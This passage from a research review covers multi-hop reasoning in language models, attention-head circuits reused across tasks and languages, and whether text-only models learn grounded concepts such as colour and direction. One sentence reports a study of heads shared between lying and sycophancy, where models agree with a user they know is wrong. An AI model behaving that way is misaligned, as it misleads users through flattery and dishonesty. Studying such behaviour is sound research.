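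GPT-6 Astra then did much better than earlier models on long chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each one at least 20 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. In one set of questions, the model had to start from a capital city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city more and more indirectly.

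| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. The test was informal, and the questions in the table are among those Subramani found most instructive. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. The compositionality gap has therefore narrowed considerably for short chains, but the best models still fail on long ones unless they can write down the steps.

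Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, a model that sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. A loop would give the model repeated chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Back-patching created such chances by hand, and Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun hoped to provide them with recurrent connections. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, an explanation Subramani finds incomplete because it does not identify a mechanism. Nobody has yet tested the loop explanation by comparing Astra with a similar model that lacks the loop.

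Astra's answers also don't show whether it works out every link in a chain. Subramani thinks the model probably doesn't skip steps on most of the questions. This is a reasonable guess, because the direct route that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in the film task was strongest where training had already tied inputs closely to final answers. Training is unlikely to have done that for a question Subramani had just invented.

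## Circuits reused across tasks and languages

A symbolic system can apply one operation to many problems. For example, a program can use the same routine to look up a phone number or a price in a list. A neural network reuses a component if the component does the same job in different tasks. Small networks trained on arithmetic reused components in some experiments and duplicated them in others. The Brown group also looked for reuse in language models trained on ordinary text.

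Critics of circuit analysis had objected that each circuit explains only one narrow task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) conceded that if a model handled every task in its own way, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. To test whether models work this way, they compared the circuits for two superficially different tasks.

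### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues had found the first circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2022. The model has to complete sentences such as "Matthew and Robert were at school, and Robert gave a ring to". The answer is the indirect object, Matthew. Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" has occurred before.
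2. Inhibition heads respond by writing a signal into the residual stream that marks the repeated name as one to avoid.
3. Mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal steers them away from Robert, so they mostly copy Matthew.

Researchers find such circuits by path patching, a refinement of activation patching. In ordinary patching, a change in one head spreads through all the later heads, so a head may matter only because it affects others. Path patching keeps the later heads' outputs fixed at their original values and lets only the part of the model being measured respond to the change. Researchers first find the heads that directly affect the answer, then work backwards to the heads that affect those, and so on.

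Merullo and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 Small did badly on their second task. They found the same circuit, plus a "negative mover head" that lowers the score of the repeated name.

### Coloured objects

In the second task, the prompt contains one solved example followed by a new question. A question might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

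The circuit begins and ends like the one for indirect objects. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second mention of "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour. In between, "content gatherer" heads carry information about the pencil to the last position, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

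Merullo and colleagues then took the top 2% of heads at each step of the analysis. Together, the two circuits contained 32 heads, of which they shared 25, or 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

Other pairs of tasks shared much less. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war that began in, for example, 1732 had 18 components, of which only three appeared in the indirect-object circuit and four in the coloured-objects circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both. All four were mover heads, which here copied the capital out of the vector for the country. The team had chosen the coloured-objects task because its solution seemed to resemble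 the known circuit, so 78% is not an estimate of the overlap between typical tasks.

### Repairing the second circuit

Shared heads might still serve different functions, so the researchers tested whether part of the first circuit would work in the second task. The inhibition heads were already active on coloured objects, but they attended to all three colours instead of only the wrong ones. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head, to 78.1%.

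The researchers had to know the answer to point the heads at the wrong colours, so 93.7% does not measure what the model could do by itself. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours almost guarantees some gain. The inhibition heads are better evidence of reuse because they act mainly through the mover heads. After the change, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%. This is the response expected from the indirect-object circuit, although the two tasks use very different sentences.

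Merullo and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 does not use the inhibition heads properly by itself because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late, but they did not test this. Biran and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for failures on two-step questions.

### Channels between heads

The inhibition heads and the mover heads are in different layers, so any signal between them has to travel through the residual stream along with everything else the model stores there. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the part of the stream that carries this signal. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

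An attention head has one matrix of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. An existing measure, the composition score, estimates how strongly an earlier head's matrix *W₁* feeds into a later head's matrix *W₂*:

*composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)*

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head ignores, the score is zero. In GPT-2, however, the score was too noisy to be useful. Heads that were known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs.

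The team therefore split each matrix into simpler ones with the singular value decomposition:

*W = s₁(u₁ ⊗ v₁) + s₂(u₂ ⊗ v₂) + … + s₆₄(u₆₄ ⊗ v₆₄)*

Each term reads from one direction and writes to one direction, with strength *s*. When the researchers scored the terms separately, they found that a single term in one inhibition head fed into the mover head far more than any of the other 63, with a score five standard deviations above the average. The heads communicated through one or two directions out of 768, which Merullo and colleagues call a low-rank channel. They did not find such a channel for every kind of interaction between heads.

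To test the channels, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head at a time, which usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of its single direction. Scaling it one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the channel carried a name's position and not the name itself.

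Copying the channels' contents between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and reversed its answer in 35% of cases. This test matters because Makelov and colleagues had warned that interventions on a few directions can produce illusory results. Their own baseline for the same task scored −8% and 0%.

### A list that gets too long

The channel also helps explain a weakness of GPT-2. In the Laundry List task, the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Accuracy falls as the list grows, and the model tends to choose the last object even when that answer is wrong. A transformer can attend to any earlier word, so its design does not obviously explain these errors.

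One direction was enough to choose between two names, but with more objects, scaling one direction mostly moved the mover head's attention to the first or last item. Merullo and colleagues therefore combined three directions from two inhibition heads and set the heads' outputs to thousands of points in the resulting three-dimensional space. Different wedge-shaped regions of this space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. Each extra object took up another wedge, and at about nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

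When the researchers then moved the outputs into the region for the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and reached about 51% with eight, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. Because this intervention also used the right answer, it shows that the channel can control the choice but doesn't show that the model could easily have chosen correctly on its own. The breakdown of the wedges is consistent with a limit on the channel's capacity, but the team searched only one grid of points and may have missed better ones.

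Merullo and colleagues relied on earlier research that had identified the interacting heads in GPT-2 Small, and their method could not handle the rotary position encodings of many newer models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) handled these encodings by first incorporating them into the token vectors. They traced low-dimensional signals between heads in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and most of the signals used a single direction.

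### Shared grammar in English and Chinese

Comparing languages is a demanding test of reuse because the same task can involve entirely different words. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOM-560M the indirect-object task in English and Chinese and recorded how often each attention head contributed strongly to the answer. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an English past-tense task. Path patching showed that the heads also had the same functions in both languages.

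Because training on both languages might have pushed BLOOM towards a common solution, the team compared GPT-2 Small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same size and design. Both used largely the same steps, although the attention heads that lowered the scores of names worked differently. This is evidence that similar algorithms can arise separately, but it is not reuse, since the models share no components.

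The researchers compared English and Chinese on the past tense, which changes an English verb ("walk" becomes "walked") but left the Chinese verbs in their sentences unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, attention heads that copied the verb mattered in both languages. Removing the last few feedforward blocks cut English accuracy from 97% to 47% but barely changed the Chinese results. This agrees with the group's earlier finding that late feedforward blocks apply transformations such as the past tense. However, the Chinese test was less sensitive, because the model's top choice was the right verb only about 25% of the time even before any blocks were removed.

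In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They studied present-tense agreement, which changes the verb for every person in Spanish but only for the third-person singular in English ("speaks"). For each language, they measured how much each attention head affected the choice of verb form. The important heads were more alike among languages that mark agreement than between those languages and ones that don't. In the third-person singular, where English verbs change, English became more like the languages that mark agreement.

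Gidi and colleagues used artificial prompts, such as a request to conjugate a named verb, and included only examples that the models got right. They found that circuit sharing follows grammatical structure under those conditions, but how far this extends to ordinary sentences is unclear.

Franco and colleagues traced how mGPT, a multilingual model, performs the indirect-object task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared many attention heads, but some of the signals those heads received were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar signals, although the comparison covered only six language pairs.

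### Recalling facts through English

When languages share a circuit, one language may use it less effectively than another. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B for facts such as a country's main religion in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model got 21.3% of the answers right. On Japanese questions that it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the English answer rising through the middle layers to become the top prediction at about layer 21, with the Japanese answer replacing it only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues proposed that the model recalls the fact through the mechanism it uses for English and then translates the answer.

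The researchers found two kinds of error. In 21.7% of the failures, the right English answer appeared but the model did not convert it into the other language. In the rest, the English answer never became the top prediction. When asked directly to translate the answers, the model got 56.1% right. Both tasks used the feedforward blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the blocks' activations had an average similarity of only 0.5 between the tasks. The model had a better mechanism for translating that it did not fully use during recall.

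To strengthen that route, the team subtracted the average activation on recall prompts from the average on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. The model then correctly translated 67.7% of the right English answers, up from 39.6%. A second vector, averaged from prompts with five solved examples and added at layer 3, strengthened the recall stage. Together the vectors improved accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. They worked better than asking the model to translate the question, answer it and translate back, but worse overall than fine-tuning or including five examples in the prompt.

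The gains support the proposed sequence of recall and translation, but only in one model, and they don't show that English is necessary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese still developed shared representations in its middle layers. Llama's reliance on English may reflect how much English it saw in training.

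### Small changes of wording

The algorithm for indirect objects depends on only one name being repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) broke this assumption with prompts in which John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and John then gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so avoiding the repeated one no longer identifies Mary. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the model reused the circuit with additional connections on these prompts. The three-step account therefore describes how these heads handle the original sentences better than it describes everything they can do.

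Even prompts that fit the assumption can produce different circuits. In GPT-2 Small, Franco and colleagues found one cluster of circuits for sentences that mention the right name first and another for sentences that mention it second. The same mover head appeared in both but received different signals. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on the wording instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found little overlap between the circuits for differently worded versions of one task, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

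Other tests found much more stable circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B as they rated text, and found that rewording the instructions changed a circuit about as much as using different examples to find it. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), 73% of the attention heads that represented a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

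Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers search for circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a head's importance varies between inputs, and that researchers average it over a limited sample before applying a threshold. A small change in importance can move a head across the threshold and alter the measured overlap. Merullo and colleagues acknowledged that they had no exact way to measure overlap, and their 78% figure depends on the 2% threshold.

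### Reuse in larger models

The overlap between tasks also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important attention heads for each of their two tasks and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, so the model seemed to be duplicating an operation in different heads more than reusing it.

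Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, raised the different objection that two circuits may share a component either because the tasks share an algorithm or because every task needs that component. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in models with up to four billion parameters. They compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing another task's. The table gives results for two automated search methods, edge attribution patching and relevance patching.

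| Parts of the circuit | Search method | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | Edge attribution | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | Relevance | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | Edge attribution | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
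| Individual neurons | Relevance | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and blocks were stable but barely task-specific. Circuits made of neurons were more specific, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next. The choice of method also made a large difference. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that edge attribution found for different tasks.

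This weakens the 78% figure as evidence of a shared algorithm, but it matters less for the rest of the Brown study. The 78% figure covers only attention heads, while feedforward blocks made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B. The circuits for years and capitals overlapped much less with the indirect-object circuit, and the repair tested what the shared heads did.

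Some newer work finds components shared by circuits that otherwise differ. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied language models' tendency to favour words already in the prompt. Searches on different word relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a component that worked across relations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for heads shared between lying and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the largest models, the shared heads were enough to produce the effect, but the models did not depend on them alone.

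Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether a head used in more than one task plays the same role in each. They gave five models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) statements about which points in a diagram had arrows between them. One task asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and another asked whether an arrow led directly from A to C. With the same statements, changing the question changed how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the model.

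In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also added a vector at an early layer that switched which statement the model read, without changing the written question. The same heads then responded to a different statement, which is compatible with reuse because a routine for reading a fact should work on any fact. But the heads' effects on later heads also changed, so finding the same head in two circuits is not enough to show that the model has reused an operation.

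## Whether text alone can teach the structure of grounded concepts

The circuits that language models use for both English and Chinese connect words with other words, but they don't show whether a model connects any word with the thing it names. That connection is called grounding, and in 2020 two computational linguists argued that models could not learn it from text alone, however much they were given.

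### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020) set out their case in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). By "form" they mean whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. By "meaning" they mean a relation that pairs each expression with the intentions people can use it to convey, and those intentions concern something outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind, and the window appears nowhere in the words. The argument runs as follows:

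1. Meaning links linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model learns by predicting text, so its training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out what lies on the other side of the link.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller illustrated the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

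In a narrower version, a system learns from a huge body of English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. If someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping, the system has no basis for an answer. Bender and Koller added that children are not a counterexample, because they learn language from people who attend to the same things they do, not from radio or television.

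A critic could reject the first premise by defining meaning differently, but the Brown experiments bear on the third. Bender and Koller accepted that a model can learn from text which words are similar, though they called similarity only a weak reflection of meaning. Pavlick and her colleagues investigated how much about meaning these similarities capture, since relations among words might mirror relations among things.

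Suppose a model has learned from text that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that the north-south and east-west lines cross at right angles. Eight ways of assigning the four names to real directions fit these facts. If someone points out north, two remain, which are mirror images. If the person also points out east, only one remains, and the model can work out south and west. A few examples could then ground a whole family of concepts, provided that the model already has the right structure.

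### Colour words and perceived colour

Colour is a convenient test case because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Pavlick, used these measurements in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They worked with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look.

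To place words in this space, the researchers used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. The position of "purple", for example, was the average position of the samples that people called purple. They then recorded the vectors for the same words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. In one version, every colour word appeared in the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is purple", so differences in context could not affect the result.

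The first test took the 18 commonest colour words and calculated how similar each pair was, once in the model and once in CIELAB. The researchers compared the two orderings with Kendall's τ:

*τ = (comparisons on which the orderings agree − comparisons on which they disagree) / all comparisons*

Unrelated orderings give a τ of about 0 and identical ones give 1. In the controlled sentences, BERT's best layer reached 0.24, meaning its ordering matched CIELAB's on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

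In the second test, a linear map predicted a colour sample's position in the CIELAB colour space from the vectors of the words people had used for it. The score was the share of variation the map explained, minus the share the same procedure explained on shuffled colours. The best layers of the three models scored between 0.76 and 0.78.

These figures look much better than the first ones, but the transformers did only slightly better than simple word statistics. Counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the linear map. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.72 on the linear map and 0.23 on the comparison of similarities. For the dispute with Bender and Koller, the size of the transformers' gain matters less than the fact that ordinary text contains the structure at all.

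Words for warm colours, such as red and orange, fitted CIELAB more closely than words for blues and greens. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted less well, presumably because such phrases contain little information about how anything looks.

The match also varies across a model's layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that it was strongest in early and middle layers and declined towards the output. The proposed explanation is that later layers serve to choose the next word, which does not require similar colours to stay close together. The match was also better for colour descriptions that contained a basic colour term than for indirect ones. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in the match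 with human perception more generally.

### Grid worlds and the misled hiker

Like probes, these comparisons show that a structure is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether models can use it. They accepted that a model trained only on text has no grounded concepts, and asked whether it could ground a whole family of them from a few examples.

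The models could read only text, so Patel and Pavlick represented small worlds as text. Each grid world had one to eight rows and columns and contained zeros and a single 1. The model had to name the position of the 1, using one of six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top, bottom) or one of eight compass directions. With the 1 in the top right corner, the compass answer was "northeast". Other questions used 367 colours, each given as an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Red, for example, is (255, 0, 0).

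Each grid prompt contained 20 solved examples followed by a new grid, and colour prompts contained about 60 examples. The researchers gave these prompts to four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They counted an answer as correct if it matched part of the correct name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red".

In the easier test, the examples covered every concept, and the new grid differed only in its size or the position of the 1. The harder test left some concepts out of the examples, so a model might see north, east and northeast and then have to recognise south, west or southwest. For colours, it saw the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red, and then had to name colours outside that region.

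GPT-3 could have passed by remembering its training data, which probably contained tables of colour codes and matrices near the word "left". Patel and Pavlick explained their control for this using the example of a hiker lost in the woods. Once the hiker learns which way is north, they also know where south is. If a companion points east and calls it north, the hiker will conclude that south is to the west. This conclusion is false, but it follows from how the two words are related, and the hiker can reach it without remembering where south really is.

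The researchers therefore built rotated worlds by turning the compass 90, 180 or 270 degrees, rotating all the colours together in RGB space, and swapping pairs such as left and right. These changes preserved the relations between the concepts but made remembered answers wrong. They also built random worlds by assigning the names to points at random, which destroyed the relations as well. A model that relies on memory should succeed only in the original world, while one that relies on relations should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random ones.

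| GPT-3's accuracy (first answer) | Original | Rotated | Random | Guessing a name from the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen grids, spatial terms | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unseen grids, compass directions | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Unseen spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Unseen compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Unseen colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

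Rotation made almost no difference to GPT-3, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. About 98% of its answers came from the right set of words, compared with 53% for the smallest GPT-2. Its errors were also sensible. The wrong colours it named were on average 96 units from the right ones in RGB space, compared with 175 for a randomly chosen colour name. For "dark red", for example, it might answer "wine".

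Even so, GPT-3 was wrong about 70% of the time on compass directions it had not seen, and that was with lenient scoring. When the researchers required an exact match, its accuracy on unseen directions fell to 0.10 in the original world and 0.09 in the rotated one, slightly below guessing. Its accuracy on colours held up better, at 0.19 and 0.20, so its success there did not depend on getting credit for answers like "red".

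When the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 scored 0.12 on "northeast" and the other compound directions, no better than guessing. A compositional system, which would build "northeast" out of "north" and "east", should have succeeded. According to Patel and Pavlick, the model could handle new compounds only when the prompt already contained some others.

The GPT-2 models scored between 0.06 and 0.14 in the original worlds, which on the grids was no better than guessing. Only one model, from 2020, succeeded, and it was more than a hundred times the size of the next largest. Because no models of intermediate size were tested, the experiment cannot show at what size the ability appears, or whether size was the cause.

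A grid of zeros and ones is still text, so Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 learned to connect some strings with other strings, as the octopus in their thought experiment can. Patel and Pavlick acknowledged that their method covers only domains that people can write down faithfully. A model can learn from text which numbers are close together, and that may be enough to tell colour codes apart, but it would not capture the content of a photograph.

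### Training on pictures and text together

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) tested whether training a model on images and text together gives it better representations of words. They studied VideoBERT, trained on about 300,000 cooking videos and their transcribed speech, and VisualBERT, trained on captioned photographs. For each, they also trained a text-only model with the same design on the same text. All the tests used text only.

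One test used questions about everyday physical tasks, such as whether to remove the gloss from furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball. Guessing would score 50%. With the most flexible of three classifiers, VideoBERT scored 63.7% and its text-only counterpart 62.4%, while VisualBERT scored 61.7% and its counterpart 58.6%. When the researchers trained probes to identify who did what to whom and other aspects of sentence meaning, the models trained with images usually did better, but only by about half a percentage point.

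The last test looked at nouns with visible properties. If a text describes a knife as sharp, the model's vector for "knife" should reflect this. Probes recovered the adjective 98% to 99% of the time from all four models, so images could hardly have improved the result. The test was also easy because a transformer can copy information about "sharp" from the neighbouring word without having learned what sharpness is.

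Yun and colleagues blamed their results on existing methods of combining images with text and did not conclude that grounding is unimportant. Their models had learned from narrow material, especially the cooking videos. Abdou and colleagues also tested VideoBERT and VisualBERT on colour words and found no major differences from the text-only models.

Tests of newer models have not clearly changed this conclusion. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models' word vectors capture sensory contrasts. Vision-language models did no better than the corresponding text-only models, and sometimes did worse. Most models scored between 50% and 70%, and BERT, an older text-only model, did best with 72%. Most models represented visual words less well than words for the other senses.

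Text does seem to leave something out, though. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study from the same year that compared how text-only models and people rate words. The models matched people best on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones.

Abdou and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and which objects have which colours. They can only have learned this through language. But blind people also touch and hear the world, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* points out, so their success does not show that language alone is enough.

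### Joining an image model to a text model

Another approach is to leave a text-only model as it is and feed it images. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) did this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They connected an image model to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a matrix *P* between them:

*input to GPT-J = P × image vector*

GPT-J received the resulting vectors in place of words. Merullo and colleagues trained *P* on about three million captioned images until GPT-J produced suitable captions. They reasoned that a matrix can do little more than rotate and stretch a space, so if this was enough for GPT-J to describe pictures, the two models probably arranged their concepts in similar ways.

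They compared three image models trained with different amounts of help from language. BEIT learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, NFRN50 learned to sort photographs into named categories, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that people also used to describe the same picture. The animal test used photographs of 50 species, and a caption counted as correct if it named the animal.

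| Image model | Caption score | Animals named correctly | Questions about pictures, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50 without training | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4 |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7 |
| NFRN50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2 |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3 |

The captions are much stronger evidence than the questions. With CLIP, the matrix alone beat the 38.7 scored by a version of the system in which the researchers also trained the image model and added trainable parts to GPT-J. On the questions, GPT-J got 37.0% right without seeing any picture. CLIP raised this by about three points, and BEIT lowered it.

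With BEIT, when GPT-J named the wrong animal, the animal it most often chose shared on average 62% of 85 listed properties with the right one, compared with 59% for CLIP. BEIT also grouped animals by features such as living in water. Merullo and colleagues concluded that a model trained only on pictures transfers coarse perceptual information, while the boundaries between named categories come from language. After BEIT was trained further to name what pictures show, its caption score rose to 45.3, higher than CLIP's.

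This is weaker evidence for matching structure than it first appears. If an image model separates zebras from horses, a matrix trained on millions of captions can learn to map zebra pictures to whatever input makes GPT-J write "zebra". It can do the same for every other animal, even if the distances between animals differ in the two models. Results with the untrained NFRN50 show that the image model must have learned something about pictures, but they do not rule out this explanation. A stricter test would allow only a rotation, which preserves all distances, and would evaluate it on concepts not used to find it.

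Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues ran such a test in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, published in 2024. They gave each concept a picture vector, averaged over many images, and a word vector, averaged over sentences from Wikipedia. If *A* holds the picture vectors and *B* the word vectors, they looked for the rotation (or reflection) *R* that makes

*‖RA − B‖*

as small as possible. They fitted it on 70% of the pairs, about 5,000 in their main set, and applied it to the rest. For each new picture vector, they then searched for the nearest of 79,059 words.

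With the best combination of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64% of the concepts and was the nearest for about 5%. When the researchers shuffled the words, the 64% fell to about 0.1%. Larger language models did better. A neighbourhood of 100 words roughly corresponds to a broad class of meanings, so the two kinds of model match on a concept's broad meaning far more often than on the exact word.

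### Coarse agreement between vision and language

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this agreement will keep growing. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on one representation of the world as they get larger, whether they learn from text or images. To measure convergence, they took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the *k* nearest images according to a vision model and the *k* nearest captions according to a language model, and counted the overlap:

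*score = number of neighbours the two models share / k*

They set *k* to 10, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged this evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours can be only loosely related to it. When the researchers added more images and captions, up to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 under the same conditions, so the measure itself still worked.

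The drop happens because each model finds better neighbours, but different ones. For a picture of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The newest language models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues found.

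Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered part of that trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They suspected that the original captions, from Wikipedia, were too short and noisy. On a set with careful, detailed captions, language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.66 with their agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a set of maths problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, which makes sense if vision and language share knowledge of the world more than skill at reasoning.

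The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measured the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. Herbst and colleagues found a gap too. Their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

The limit may come partly from how language models learn. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that models trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under certain conditions, including that each model learns by predicting one observation of a scene from another. Language models instead predict the next word from earlier text in the same document, and parts of a document often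 don't describe the same scene. A 109-million-parameter text model that met the conditions agreed with vision models better than any language model they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. This suggests that text can teach more of the shared structure than language models usually learn from it. But someone has to know which texts describe the same scene, and that knowledge may itself be a small amount of grounding.

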